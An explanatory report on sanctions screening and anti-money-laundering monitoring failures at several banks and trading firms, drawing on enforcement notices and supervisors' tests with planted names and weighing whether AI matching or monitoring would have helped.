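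The broker also failed to screen some orders for restricted securities. When a customer who had borrowed to invest fell short of collateral, the firm's software sold shares automatically, and those orders bypassed the check. Staff closed one true alert about a designated customer as a false positive. They took more than a month to block another such customer because the firm had too few people to review alerts and no clear procedure for ranking them.

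The firm found these faults through reviews it began in 2018, although some lasted until 2024. OFAC (2025) notes that the violations made up less than 0.0001% of trading volume. An auditor checking trades at random would have had little chance of finding one, but trying to log in through a Crimean address would have exposed the missing entry at once.

### Alerts that led nowhere at Bank of America

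In October 2026 Bank of America agreed to pay OFAC $11,662,930 over 475 apparent violations. Mr. Sanctions' *Bank of America, N.A. Settles with OFAC for $11,662,930* (2026), an account on a specialist website, traces them to several unrelated faults. In the most expensive fault, a vendor's directory that the bank used to route payments abroad listed banks that the United States had blocked. The bank screened these payments but still sent 403 of them, worth $14.3 million, to or through blocked banks.

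Some payments went out before the bank had updated its filter, and analysts approved others by mistake. A third group was released without reaching an analyst, under a suppression rule that automatically released any alert that exactly matched one an analyst had already cleared as false. Such rules save a great deal of repeated work, but if an analyst clears an alert wrongly, they repeat the error for every later match. A reviewer who sampled only the alerts that analysts had handled would not have seen the automatic releases.

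The customer screening system ranked alerts as low or medium priority even when a customer's name and date of birth both matched a designated person's exactly. Review of these alerts was delayed, and three designated individuals made 31 transactions between September 2021 and February 2024. The bank took six months to correct the ranking after the issue first came up.

Outdated lists caused further violations. For five weeks in May and June 2023, a vendor error kept changes to the US sanctions list out of the file Bank of America screened against. Another US bank then blocked one of the resulting payments. This should have alerted Bank of America, but it did not catch the error until about a month later. In February 2025, a fault in its own systems kept a day's new designations out of the filter, and the update was not fully active for nearly a week.

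The bank did not always fix a fault when it found one. It had known since March 2022 that blocked banks were in its routing directory, yet it made only one narrow search of past payments, and it learned the full extent of the problem after OFAC demanded information in January 2025. In an earlier case, OFAC found that the bank's screening tool could not recognise people with multi-part surnames. At least one compliance official knew this by October 2006, but the bank did not solve the problem until February 2009.

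Backlogs also explain much of the largest recent British case. In August 2026 OFSI fined Citibank's London branch £4.7 million, mostly over breaches between February and November 2022, when Britain was adding Russian names to its sanctions list unusually quickly. OFSI's *Imposition of Monetary Penalty* (2026) attributes the breaches partly to delays in reviewing and escalating alerts. Testing the filter at normal volumes would not have shown how well staff could handle a surge in alerts.

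### The cases side by side

The durations below cover the known breaches or faults, but the underlying weakness may have lasted longer. Lloyds, for example, went without a commercial sanctions list for a long time after the Bank of Scotland breach.

| Case | What the firm's policy or design provided for | What the system or staff did | Failure type | How long | Who found it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
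| Starling Bank | Screening against UK, EU, UN and US lists | Compared individuals with 39 of 3,088 people on the UK list | Coverage | Five and a half years | The bank's second line |
| Bank of Scotland | Automatic screening of customers for sanctions | Missed a respelled name, then a reviewer misread the customer's status | Detection, then response | 18 days | The bank, while investigating a related account |
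| MidFirst | Daily checks of all customers, as the bank understood its contract | Checked most existing customers monthly | Coverage | 14 days | The vendor's monthly check |
| TradeStation | Two location checks on mobile users | One was off, and the other saw a US server's address | Coverage and data | Nearly a year with both broken | The firm |
| Interactive Brokers | Blocking of users in places under sanctions | Omitted Crimea, then Sevastopol, from the block list | Coverage | Until June 2021 | The firm's own review |
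| Bank of America, vendor's list | Screening against the current US list | Used a file without recent changes | Coverage | Five weeks | The bank, a month after another bank blocked a payment |
| Bank of America, alert ranking | Review of alerts in order of priority | Ranked exact matches low or medium | Response | About two and a half years | Not stated |

### Would an AI matcher have done better?

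None of these authorities blames AI. Most of the parts that failed followed fixed rules, such as a restriction by citizenship and residence, a monthly schedule, a table of blocked locations and a rule for repeating past decisions. The name-matching software is harder to classify, because the notices seldom describe it and vendors' labels are unreliable. *AI and Machine Learning in Sanctions Screening* (2025), from Silent Eight, which sells such tools, warns that some products marketed as machine learning are rules engines with minor changes. The cases therefore provide no direct evidence of how AI matchers perform, but they show where one could have made a difference.

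Replacing each bank's name matching with an AI model trained on many pairs of spellings would not have prevented these failures, because each happened before any matching took place. At Starling, the model would have compared 3.5 million customers with only 39 people, perhaps very accurately. At MidFirst, it would still have run only once a month on most customers. At Bank of America, it would have used the same outdated file. TradeStation's problem involved locations rather than names, and a better location check would still have received the address of an American server.

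A learned name matcher might well have prevented the failure at Bank of Scotland. A model that had seen enough Russian names in English would probably treat "Dmitri" and "Dimitry" as the same name, and it should also cope with multi-part surnames. This is the best argument for AI in the cases, but OFSI considered that better handling of the letter changes or a richer list might each have been enough, and neither requires AI. A learned matcher may also handle Russian names well but names from a language with few training examples badly, so good results on the first would not justify confidence in the second.

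AI could also help with the response failures. Interactive Brokers had too few reviewers, and Bank of America got more alerts than it was ready for when it rescreened all its customers in September 2023. One alert concerned a business with a designated owner. An analyst had missed that owner before, and the bank did not recognise the link until about July 2024. A model that sorted alerts well might have moved this one up the queue. But a simple rule is enough to put exact matches first, and the bank could have written and tested one years earlier.

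The new risks come mainly from models that learn from past decisions. Bank of America's suppression rule released an alert only if it exactly matched an earlier one, which limited how far a mistake could spread. A model trained on the same clearances will also apply them to alerts that are only similar. If analysts once cleared a blocked bank by mistake, the model might also discount alerts on its subsidiaries, which no one had reviewed.

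A model could recreate Starling's fault without anyone changing a setting. At a British retail bank, nearly all alerts about listed people with no link to the UK will be false. A model that learns from decisions on those alerts may come to discount such people, which is close to what Starling's filter did. Starling's engineers could find the restriction in the system's configuration and correct it within two weeks, but a learned pattern has no single setting to correct. It would also probably leave enough alerts about other people for the monthly total to look normal, so the seven months of zeros that revealed Starling's fault might never occur.

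### Why the record cannot show how common failures are

A screening fault becomes public only if someone discovers it, and in most OFAC and OFSI cases it must also have let through something the law forbids. If a bank's filter misses respelled names but no designated person ever applies for an account, there is no breach to punish. The FCA can act on weak controls without proof of a breach, as it did with Starling.

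The authority must then decide to publish. According to Travers Smith's *UK Sanctions Update*, OFSI is likely to handle less severe cases by sending a private warning letter or publishing the details without a fine. OFAC also sends private warnings. TradeStation had received one earlier in 2021 about other faults in its location checks, and the warning became public only because the broker later broke the rules again. Small cases are sometimes published, and OFSI's public list of decisions, *Financial sanctions enforcement*, includes a £5,000 penalty on Raphael & Sons in 2019.

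Response failures are more likely to clear these hurdles because they leave an alert on file for an investigator to find. A detection failure surfaces only if something else exposes the customer, such as the related account at Bank of Scotland. The table contains only one detection failure, but this does not show that such failures are rare.

Long faults are also more likely than short ones to appear in enforcement records. Suppose 100 firms have a fault that lasts one month and ten have a fault that lasts five years, and each month of a fault has a 1% chance of leading to a published case. The short faults would produce about one case. Each long fault would have a 45% chance of producing one (1 − 0.99⁶⁰ = 0.45), so the ten would produce between four and five. Long faults would then make up about 82% of published cases but only 9% of all faults. Starling's case shows that a fault can last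 five and a half years at a supervised bank, but it is not evidence of how long a typical fault lasts.

The last column of the table, which shows that firms found most of these faults themselves, needs similar care because a firm that reports its own breach usually pays less. Bank of Scotland's penalty fell by half for this reason, and TradeStation's settlement came to a quarter of the value of the trades. OFSI's newer guidance caps the combined discount for disclosure and cooperation at 30%, which may bring fewer firms forward. Citibank disclosed most of its breaches, but OFSI learned of some by other means.

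Penalty amounts also don't measure how badly a control worked. OFAC's calculations start largely from the value of the transactions, which depends on who happened to be a customer. MidFirst paid no penalty, although its misunderstanding affected nearly all its customers. TRACE International's *A Treasury Enforcement Action Echoes the Administration’s Anti-Corruption Priorities* reports that Bank of America's settlement was less than 1% of the $1.21 billion in penalties the US Treasury announced that day. The rest concerned money laundering.

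To estimate how common weak filters are, a supervisor has to examine firms without waiting for a breach, as the FCA does in its tests with planted names. Case reports are more useful for choosing what to test. Using only these reports, a tester could decide to count list entries, screen a name with typical Russian variants, include a customer who becomes a designated person at midday, and simulate a log-in from Sevastopol.

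Enforcement records also appear long after firms discover the faults. MidFirst's case took about 21 months from discovery to publication, Starling's 20, Bank of Scotland's nearly three years and TradeStation's almost four. At that pace, faults firms discover in AI screening systems during 2026 would become public between late 2027 and 2030. The lack of AI cases so far is therefore poor evidence that those systems work.

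## Failures in transaction monitoring and trading models

Unlike sanctions screening, transaction monitoring has no official list of names to start from, so firms mostly write rules, also called scenarios, that describe suspicious behaviour. One rule might flag a customer who deposits cash just below a reporting limit five times in a week. Analysts review the alerts, and the firm reports any remaining suspicion to the authorities.

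### Sixty million transactions at Metro Bank

Metro Bank, a British retail bank, switched on an automated monitoring system on 6 June 2016. By 17 December 2020, the bank had failed to monitor at least 60,483,951 of roughly 1.008 billion transactions, or 6.0%. The unmonitored transactions were worth more than £51 billion. In November 2024 the FCA fined the bank £16,675,200, reduced from £23,821,700 because it settled.

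The monitoring system required separate customer, account and transaction records, and it rejected any transaction without a matching account record. If a customer opened an account and used it the same day, the account record was dated one day after the processing day. The program that copied records into the monitoring system selected those dated one day before the processing day, so it left the account out. The monitoring system then rejected every transaction on that account until something in the account record changed.

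This date error alone kept 46.7 million transactions, worth £31.6 billion, out of monitoring. Another 13.8 million also went unmonitored, but Metro could not say how many were missed because of this error and how many because of other problems with its data. The date error probably explains most of them, because rejected transactions fell from 1,352,665 in July 2019, when the bank fixed the error, to 438 in August.

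Before the launch, Metro's technology staff saw the risk that records would be rejected. In January 2018 the committee that oversaw financial crime agreed to review the problem, then removed the decision from its final minutes because the concern had "no context" and nobody had substantiated it. With no action on record, the committee had no reminder to ask for evidence, and the problem did not appear in its papers for more than a year.

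In April 2018, more junior staff warned in a report that the bank never compared the records in its database with those in the monitoring system, so a missing record "may fail silently". The report described the missing check almost exactly, but a supervisor who asked only for the committee's final minutes would have seen no problem.

Nobody knew how large the gap was. The staff report put rejections at 10.8% of transactions in March 2018, a summary for senior managers put them at about 26%, and a consultancy estimated about 20% a year later. Internal bookkeeping entries made the gap harder to measure. They needed no monitoring, but the bank sent them to the system anyway, and it rejected thousands a day. In August 2018 a risk board that had ranked the problem among its top five assigned it to a junior member who was moving to another team, and stopped tracking it. The consultancy pointed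 out in March 2019 that nobody seemed to have checked whether the data were complete, but rated this only a medium priority. Metro found the date error that April while testing an upgrade to its main banking system.

The bank later ran its rules on the missing accounts and the same customers' other accounts. This produced 15,108 alerts, 153 new reports to the authorities and 43 notices closing customers' accounts. A coding error in the review left out more than 1,400 customers until an audit found it.

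The law firm Hickman & Rose's *Metro Bank* notes that the FCA had also criticised automated monitoring at NatWest, HSBC and Santander within three years, and that problems with input data, such as the incomplete data at Metro, seemed to recur.

### Five faulty rules at Coinbase Europe

At Coinbase Europe, the Irish arm of an American cryptocurrency exchange, the transactions reached the monitoring system, but five of its 21 rules failed to recognise some of them. These rules compared blockchain addresses, which work roughly like account numbers, with lists of addresses linked to crime. According to the Central Bank of Ireland's *Settlement Notice* (2025), three configuration errors prevented some matches. Between 23 April 2021, when Irish money-laundering law began to apply to the firm, and 29 April 2022, the system did not fully monitor 30,442,437 transactions. They made up about 31% of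 the firm's transactions and were worth about €176 billion.

Insurance Journal's *Irish Regulator Fines Coinbase Europe 21.5 Million Euros Over Monitoring Failures* (2025) reported Coinbase's statement that it had fixed the errors within two to three weeks of detecting them, and the dates in the notice support this. But the errors dated from the rules' launch in October 2020, so the first went unnoticed for ten months and the other two for seventeen. An outside reviewer found those two during a model validation in April 2022. This is good evidence that validation can expose faults that daily operation does not, although this validation came long after launch.

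After correcting the rules, Coinbase still had to deal with the transactions they had missed. It reran the corrected rules, and they flagged 255,125 transactions, 184,790 of which needed further review. That review began only in May 2023 and ended in March 2025. It led to 2,708 reports to the authorities, some more than three years after the transaction.

Coinbase Europe told its supervisor, the Central Bank of Ireland, about a different problem. The firm had outsourced its monitoring to an American sister company, which knew of the first error in August 2021 but sent the Irish firm no detailed account until February 2023. Meanwhile, Coinbase Europe was applying to register with the Central Bank. It disclosed a backlog of alerts, which it attributed to a surge in customers, and described its plans to catch up. As far as the firm knew, this was the whole problem, and its assurances helped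 it gain registration in December 2022. A working system produces a backlog when too few people review its alerts, so the disclosure gave the supervisor no reason to suspect the monitoring rules.

Senior managers knew about the fault by May 2023, so ignorance does not excuse the firm's later delay in disclosing it. Staff worried in internal messages that the regulator, which had not yet heard of the firm's review, would have a "material negative reaction" to further delay in completing it. In August the firm still attributed overdue alerts to fluctuating customer numbers in its annual questionnaire. In October managers told the board that clearing the original backlog would "give the Central Bank comfort". The firm disclosed the fault on 21 November 2023, and its fine of €21,464,734 included an increase for the delay.

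### Approved models that changed at Two Sigma

A validation file describes a model as it was when the validators examined it. At Two Sigma, a New York investment firm that trades on forecasts from computer models, an employee could change a model after validation. In January 2025 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) announced that two of the firm's companies would pay $90 million in penalties. The SEC found that employees had recognised weaknesses by March 2019, including poor control over access to the models' parameters, the stored numbers that shape their forecasts. The firm did not address these weaknesses until August 2023.

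The SEC's *Quantitative Model Developer Charged with Defrauding Registered Investment Advisers* (2025) alleges that Jian Wu, who built models at Two Sigma, had by then used that access to secretly alter at least 14 of them between November 2021 and August 2023. He allegedly told the firm that the models made unique forecasts when they effectively copied those of its other models, and earned millions of dollars in extra pay as a result. In a parallel criminal case, the U.S. Department of Justice alleges that Two Sigma had approved and released the models before Wu changed them.

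Copying a forecast does harm because the firm then counts it twice. If a firm gives ten models equal weight and one starts to copy another, the copied forecast's weight rises from 10% to 20%, and the firm bets more on it than it intended. The SEC alleges that Two Sigma traded securities for clients in amounts and concentrations that departed from its strategies, and that this cost certain clients at least $165 million. Two Sigma repaid those clients.

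The approval process failed because it did not cover changes made after release. An auditor could have read an accurate approval file for a model that the firm was no longer running. A nightly comparison of live and approved parameters would have revealed each change, provided that the models' developers could not edit the results. The comparison would not have shown which changes were harmful, but the firm could also have measured how closely each model's forecasts followed the others'.

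### The Dutch central bank against bunq

bunq, a Dutch online bank, openly used AI in its checks on customers. According to Allen & Overy's *Bunq decision leaves room for financial institutions to tailor Customer Due Diligence*, it gave each new customer a "regular user profile" that it had derived from data analysis and AI. Such a profile might describe someone aged 18 to 60 who makes up to 150 payments a month and holds no more than €10,000. Most customers fitted it, and bunq used it as the basis for monitoring them.

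De Nederlandsche Bank (DNB), the Dutch central bank, objected that assigning everyone the same profile did not show why a particular customer wanted an account. In July 2019 it ordered bunq to change its approach. Holland FinTech (2022) reports that DNB believed the technologies bunq used had not led to adequate customer checks or monitoring.

bunq went to court, and on 18 October 2022 the Trade and Industry Appeals Tribunal ruled largely in its favour. The law requires a bank to establish the purpose of a customer relationship, the tribunal found, but it does not prescribe how, so bunq could use its profiles for this and monitor transactions on that basis. DNB had not proved that the method broke the law, as Vixio's *'A Historic Day'* (2022) reported. bunq did lose on some points. DNB's *Response to Tribunal ruling in bunq case* (2022) lists proven breaches in how the bank investigated the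 source of customers' funds, identified the owners behind corporate customers and handled politically exposed persons.

bunq (2022) called the ruling a landmark victory over a strategy it considered antiquated and ineffective. But the tribunal had decided whether the law allowed the method, and its ruling is not evidence of how many launderers the profiles catch.

By then DNB was already examining individual customer files. It obtained data on bunq's customers and their transactions, with the identities masked, and used a machine learning method called an isolation forest to pick retail customers worth investigating. The method repeatedly splits customers at random points, such as above or below a certain monthly spend. If a few splits are enough to separate a customer from everyone else, that customer is unusual. Examiners combined the results with their own knowledge to choose 15 retail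 customers, and selected 11 business customers by hand. They later added ten more customers, four of them chosen by bunq.

DNB's *Besluit tot het opleggen van een bestuurlijke boete aan bunq B.V* (2025), its decision to fine the bank €2.6 million, is based on four of these files, all for customers whom bunq itself rated high-risk. The monitoring system had raised alerts on these customers, but analysts often closed the alerts without giving reasons, or with reasons that DNB could not follow. When analysts investigated, they usually looked at one transaction and ignored the rest of the customer's behaviour. The failures were mainly in the response to alerts, but DNB also found striking transactions that the system had failed to flag.

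One of the four was a flower trader that bunq had expected to move between €20,000 and €40,000 a month. Within months the trader expected to move €1.5 million. It named suppliers in Kenya, Ecuador, Colombia and Israel, but its records showed no payments to or from those countries. Large sums arrived from Russia and Belarus, and much of the money went on to the Czech Republic and Lithuania. An analyst who reviewed the trader's explanation wrote that its documents "show full transparency from the user" and proposed clearing the account, and a colleague agreed.

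bunq argued that DNB had chosen the files carelessly, which DNB denied. DNB (2025) rejected bunq's formal objection that October, though this was DNB reviewing its own decision and not a court ruling. The dispute over selection matters less for the fine than for what one can infer from it. A few badly handled files can prove a breach, but files that DNB picked because they looked risky can't show how often bunq's analysts make such mistakes.

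### Who has to prove that an AI method works

The tribunal left the burden of proof with the supervisor, DNB, which had to show that bunq's profiles broke the law. The bank did not first have to show that the profiles caught criminals. This makes sense because banks that had to prove every new method to a supervisor's satisfaction would tend to keep older rules the supervisor already knew, even if those rules worked badly.

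The difficulty is that the bank holds the data. DNB partly overcame this in the second case by collecting customer and transaction data and showing what had happened to particular alerts. But an outlier model and bunq's profiles would both miss a launderer who makes 100 ordinary-looking payments a month and keeps a balance of €5,000.

British and Irish authorities took an easier route by relying on the firm's duty to check its own system. The FCA did not have to prove that anyone had laundered money through Metro, because the bank had failed to check that its data were complete. Coinbase Europe admitted that its controls "did not operate to prevent and detect" money laundering, and the Central Bank of Ireland also pointed to its guidelines, under which firms should regularly test automated rules and thresholds. In practice this shifts much of the burden to the firm, since one with no test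 records is in difficulty even if its system works. The approach would suit AI well, because a supervisor would only need to show that the bank had never checked its model, without explaining why the model missed something.

No enforcement action from 2025 or 2026 appears to treat machine learning or generative AI as the control that failed. Metro and Coinbase used rule-based systems, the problem at Two Sigma was access to the models, and DNB fined bunq mostly for how its analysts handled alerts. One lending case comes close. In July 2025 the student lender Earnest paid $2.5 million to settle claims by Massachusetts's attorney general, who alleged among other things that it had not adequately tested its AI lending models for discrimination. However, those models decided who got a loan and were not controls against a specific harm.

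### Counting records, alerts and changes

A fairly simple check could have exposed the main fault in each of the four cases.

| Case | Failure type | How long | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metro Bank | Data | Just over three years | Compare the accounts in the bank's database with those in the monitoring system |
| Coinbase Europe | Detection, then response | 18 months for the faulty rules, then almost three years to review missed transactions | Compare each rule's alerts with an independent count of matches |
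| Two Sigma | Coverage | At least 21 months of alleged changes | Compare live parameters with approved ones |
| bunq | Response, with some detection | 17 months examined | Reopen closed alerts and read the reasons |

Whether a reconciliation check catches missing data depends on what it compares. Since December 2020 Metro has counted the records its database sends each day and compared the total with those the monitoring system accepts plus those it rejects. If the database sent 1,000 transactions and the system accepted 940 and rejected 60 because of the old date error, the totals would agree and nobody would get a warning. The check would also miss the account records that the program never sent. The FCA believes that effective reconciliation, meaning a comparison of the data at both ends, could have exposed the error sooner. That is right if the bank also monitors the number of rejections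 or compares the accounts held in each system. When Metro finally compared accounts in July 2019, it found about 238,000 missing.

Alert counts have a similar weakness. Coinbase's errors suppressed an average of nearly 700 alerts a day, but a chart of alerts over time would have shown no sudden drop, because the rules had been faulty since their launch. Starling Bank's seven months without an alert were much easier to recognise as a fault. To find an error that has always been there, a firm needs an independent estimate of how many alerts to expect. Coinbase could have searched separately for transactions involving listed addresses and compared the total with the number of alerts its rules had raised.

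A trend in alert counts can reveal faults that begin later, if the counts are large enough. When a rule raises an average of 100 independent alerts a day, the daily count will usually stay between 80 and 120, so a fall to 60 deserves attention. A rule that averages four a day will have a day with no alerts about once every 55 days by chance, but it should almost never go a week without one. Real alerts come in clusters, so their counts vary more than those of independent alerts, and some false alarms are inevitable.

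These checks need to be adapted for AI. A model that gives each customer a single risk score has no separate rules to count, so a bank would have to track alerts by product, country or type of customer. Retraining a model legitimately changes thousands of parameters at once, so the bank's change log has to record who approved each version and which tests it passed.

Checking the reasons for closed alerts may also become harder. A bank can easily count the alerts its analysts closed without an explanation, and at bunq that count would have revealed a problem. A language model could bring the count to zero by writing a fluent explanation for every alert. The flower trader's file at bunq did contain a written reason for clearing the account, but a reviewer had to compare it with the payments to see that it was wrong.

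## Supervisors' tests with planted names

A bank can find missing transactions by comparing two totals, but it has no similar way to count the sanctioned customers its name filter has missed. A supervisor can instead test the filter with planted names that it should flag. Several supervisors have run such tests since 2017, and the results are the most direct published evidence of whether screening works.

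### How the FCA tests a filter

The FCA began rolling out its test in July 2022, according to UK Finance, a trade body for British banks. Each firm loads an artificial dataset of names derived from the official sanctions list. Some names are exact copies, and others differ slightly, for instance in spelling. A system succeeds when it raises an alert that identifies the right sanctioned party, rather than a different person with a similar name.

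Exact and altered names test different parts of the system, as *Seminar on Thematic Review of AIs' Sanctions Screening Systems* (McGlynn, 2018) explains for a similar test by the Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA), which supervises the territory's banks. Exact names test whether the bank's copy of the list is complete, while altered names test whether the fuzzy matching rules and the alert threshold are well set. If a filter misses an exact name, lowering the threshold may not help, because the entry may be garbled or missing from the bank's copy.

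The FCA's *Sanctions systems and controls* (2023) reports on the first round, when the regulator had assessed more than 90 firms, including banks, wealth managers, insurers and payment firms. Most of the firms could show that their software had fuzzy matching. But in the tests, some systems missed sanctioned people after minor changes to their names, and some raised no alert for certain names on the official list. Some firms could not justify the omissions. Other systems were so sensitive that they overwhelmed analysts with false alerts. The FCA gave no percentages. A questionnaire would probably have made the firms look better, because most could truthfully have answered that they used fuzzy matching.

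### What the 90% and 75% measure

The FCA published its first figures in May 2026. For exact names, 90% of "alerts raised during testing" identified the right party. For altered names, 75% did. As the FCA words them, these figures are shares of the alerts raised, whereas a detection rate is a share of the names sent. The table shows three invented filters, each tested with 100 altered names, that would all score 75% on the FCA's wording.

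| What the filter does | Alerts | Right alerts | Share of alerts that are right | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raises no alert for 20 names and the wrong alert for another 20 | 80 | 60 | 75% | 60% |
| Raises one alert for every name, a quarter of them wrong | 100 | 75 | 75% | 75% |
| Finds 90 names and also raises 30 alerts about other people | 120 | 90 | 75% | 90% |

The FCA presents the 90% figure as evidence that firms were generally effective at identifying exact names, so it may have meant the share of names, but the text is ambiguous.

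The FCA does not state how many firms took the test, how many names each firm received or how the results varied between firms. Its figure of more than 150 firms covers all those whose sanctions controls it had proactively assessed since February 2022, and that work also covered governance, risk assessments and checks on customers. An overall figure of 90% could mean that ten firms each found 90 names out of 100, or that nine firms found every name and the tenth found none. The supervisor should look for names that every firm finds difficult in the first case, but urgently visit the tenth firm in the second.

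### Why listed names raised no alert

The result for exact names is more surprising, because even a filter without fuzzy matching should find a name copied from the list. The FCA traced failures to several faults, many of which arise before the software compares spellings.

Some faults were in the lists themselves. Vendors supplied lists with errors or missing entries, because the data were poor or because records changed as they moved between systems. Some updates to the UK list arrived late or failed. A test drawn from the government's list can expose late updates only if it includes people designated in the past few days.

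Default settings also excluded one-word names and names with digits. This goes further than the Wolfsberg Group's advice on weak aliases, because a default rule cannot distinguish a nickname from a person's only name or a company's registered name. For example, the filter would ignore a payment to a hypothetical listed company called Zavod 41. Some firms could not show that senior managers had recently reviewed such exclusions. The FCA regards it as good practice to approve each exclusion formally and to have another control for the excluded names.

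Titles in list entries can lower match scores, as can titles in customers' names. Some firms removed titles inconsistently when loading the list, and others merged them into the name. If the list entry reads "General Viktor Hald" and the bank strips titles only from its customers' names, the customer Viktor Hald scores 58 out of 100 under the character-counting method.

Long names exceeded some systems' character limits. In some cases staff had to handle them by hand, so the firm at least knew something was wrong. In others, the names raised no alert. A limit of 40 characters could exclude companies with long registered names and people whose full names have five or six parts.

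Other faults lay in the matching. Some systems could not easily recognise variants of a name, including names from outside the Latin alphabet. The FCA learned through a breach that a wholesale bank's filter recognised ships only when a payment message gave the name with a prefix or in a particular format. To use an invented example, it would have flagged "MV Northern Dawn" but missed "Northern Dawn". A test with plain ship names could have found this fault before the payments went through.

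Firms that had to ask their vendor why their system missed a name were poorly placed to fix the fault. Adding the missed name to an internal watchlist takes a minute and improves the score in the next test, but it fixes only that name. If the cause is a character limit, a firm that knows this can search the official list for every name over the limit and rescreen its customers against those names.

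### How many names a test needs

Suppose a filter catches each test name with probability d, independently of the others. It catches all n names with probability dⁿ, so the chance of at least one miss is 1 − dⁿ. For at least a 95% chance of a miss, the test needs log 0.05 ÷ log d names, rounded up.

| True detection rate | Chance of a miss in 10 names | In 50 names | In 300 names | Names needed for a 95% chance |
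|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 94% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | 11 |
| 90% | 65% | 99.5% | Over 99.9% | 29 |
| 99% | 10% | 39% | 95% | 299 |
| 99.9% | 1% | 5% | 26% | 2,995 |

Supervisors can therefore expose a bad filter with a few test names. Starling Bank's list was cut to 39 of 3,088 names, so one name drawn at random from the full list would reveal the fault 98.7% of the time, and two names would reveal it 99.98% of the time.

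Showing that a filter is good takes much more testing. If the true miss rate is m, the probability of testing n names with no misses is (1 − m)ⁿ, which is close to e⁻ᵐⁿ when m is small. This probability falls to about 5% when mn equals 3, so after a clean run, a tester can be 95% confident that the miss rate is below roughly 3/n. That limit is about 10% for 30 names and 1% for 300. At the hypothetical bank with 50 designated customers, a 10% miss rate would mean five missed people, so a clean run of 30 names could not rule out a filter nearly as bad as the one the bank already had.

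Comparing firms requires large samples too. If one firm finds 75 of 100 names and another finds 82 of a different 100, two equally good filters would differ by at least that much about a quarter of the time by chance. Giving both firms the same names makes the comparison more precise, because neither can get an easier set.

The formula assumes that names pass or fail independently, but a filter's failures often follow a rule. A filter that ignores digits, for example, will miss every name that contains one. If such names make up 1% of the list, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one, but if they make up 0.1%, the chance is only 26%. A tester who suspects this fault can plant one name with a digit instead of relying on a random sample. The best test includes a few names chosen for each known weakness and a large random sample for unknown ones.

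Testers can check exact names without sampling, because a computer can run the whole official list through the filter. Altered names are harder to test because there are so many possibilities. A ten-letter name has 250 variants with one letter replaced and 28,125 with two replaced. Most are absurd, so the tester has to choose the plausible ones, and that choice largely determines the score. "Viktor" and "Victor" are easy for a filter to match, but an Arabic name that two passport offices have converted into Latin letters differently can be much harder.

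### Similar tests elsewhere

Hong Kong's June 2017 test had the same basic design as the FCA's. An outside company ran it and compared each bank with its peers. The HKMA's *Feedback from Thematic Reviews of AIs’ Sanctions Screening Systems* (2018), where "AIs" means authorised institutions, gives no detection rates. It reports that most banks could explain their settings to some degree, while a few relied on their vendors and could not say why they had chosen those settings. Most banks found it hard to test effectiveness themselves because they needed dummy data with known answers.

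The Central Bank of the UAE (CBUAE) tested the name and payment screening of 30 institutions in September 2020. Its *Sanctions Screening Testing Thematic Review* (2021) is a rare source of percentages, but they are global benchmarks from July 2020, not results for the 30 institutions. For customer names, the benchmark score was 97.46% for exact entries and 90.59% for altered ones. For payments, the scores were 96.26% and 91.82%. Comparing these figures with British firms' lower scores of 90% and 75% means little, because the two supervisors may have counted different things and outsiders cannot tell whose alterations were harder.

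In June 2023, the Jersey Financial Services Commission published the results of a screening test of 23 firms. AML Analytics ran the test for the commission, using the names of sanctioned people, politically exposed persons and a few people in neither group. Nineteen firms had no findings and four had one each. Three of the four were using outdated versions of a screening tool, and the fourth wasn't using the fuzzy matching available to it. In two cases, the supervisor noticed the fault because one of the firm's tools caught a name that another missed. Any firm with two tools could make that comparison itself.

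Sweden's financial supervisor, Finansinspektionen (FI), tested 19 banks, and FI's *The banks can strengthen their sanction screening* reports that none of them found every listed name in the test environment. This result could occur whether the banks' filters were very good or bad. Even if each bank had a detection rate of 99.5%, there would be an 88% chance that all 19 missed at least one name in a test of 1,000. Only the banks' individual scores could show how good their filters were.

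The Finnish supervisor, FIN-FSA, combined a questionnaire with a test. More than half the companies in its review had outsourced the maintenance of their screening systems, and among the companies that took the test, those that outsourced did worse on both exact and altered names. Outsourcing may have caused the difference, since a vendor who maintains a system for many clients has less reason to tune it for any one of them. But small firms with few specialists are also more likely to outsource, and they might have done badly anyway.

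AML Analytics, which tested Jersey's firms and sells such tests, describes two more reviews from 2026 in its article *Sanctions Screening Regulatory Requirements in 2026*. The UAE's Capital Market Authority examined 46 systems and found that they did well on exact names but varied on harder cases, such as Arabic names written in Latin letters. Gibraltar's Gambling Commissioner found that some gambling firms missed even exact entries, and settled an enforcement case with one licence holder. It also found that the same technology gave "materially different results" depending on its configuration. A vendor's certificate for a product is therefore weak evidence that a particular firm's filter works.

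| Supervisor | Who took the test | Published result |
|---|---|---|
| HKMA, 2017 | A group of banks | No rates, and a few banks could not explain their settings |
| CBUAE, 2020 | 30 institutions | Global benchmarks only |
| JFSC, 2023 | 23 firms | Four firms with one finding each |
| FI | 19 banks | None found every name |
| FIN-FSA | Some firms from a wider review | Weaker results where firms had outsourced maintenance |
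| UAE Capital Market Authority, 2026 | 46 systems | Strong on exact names, variable on harder ones |
| Gibraltar's Gambling Commissioner, 2026 | Gambling firms | Some missed exact names |

These tests suggest that weak screening extends beyond a few careless firms, but they don't reliably show how common it is. Jersey's figure was four firms out of 23 (17%), but even if the JFSC had picked the firms at random, the true share could be between about 5% and 39%. Supervisors also set their own standards for what counts as a finding.

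A filter can reach a perfect detection rate by flagging every name, so supervisors in Hong Kong, Jersey and the UAE also measured false alerts. The CBUAE found that some institutions had pursued detection and ignored the number of alerts, and warned that exhausted analysts may then overlook true matches. Suppose a filter catches 90% of designated persons and analysts recognise 98% of those, so the bank identifies 88%. If a lower threshold raises the filter's rate to 98% but the extra work cuts the analysts' rate to 85%, the bank identifies only 83%, even though a planted-name test of the filter alone would show an improvement.

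### Searching 15 million real customers

For its latest review, the *Thematic Review on Compliance with Screening Against UAE Local List* (2026), the CBUAE collected about 15 million customer records from all the banks it licenses and ran them through its own filter instead of planting names. It compared the records with the country's terrorism list, which had 290 entries, and later compared a newer set of records with the 1,000 entries on the UN list. Staff then checked possible matches against nationality, date of birth, passport number and other details.

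The search produced 15 matches with the local list and five with the UN list, two of which were partial. The CBUAE asked the banks concerned for proof of what they had done. The banks had already detected and reported the matches and restricted the accounts, although two reports about one name were late. The office that issues the local list had ruled that name a false match. The CBUAE concluded that screening across the sector was effective.

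This design covers two things that a test with planted names usually misses. It uses actual customers, so it can expose a bank that never screened some of its accounts, and it follows each match through to the freeze and the report.

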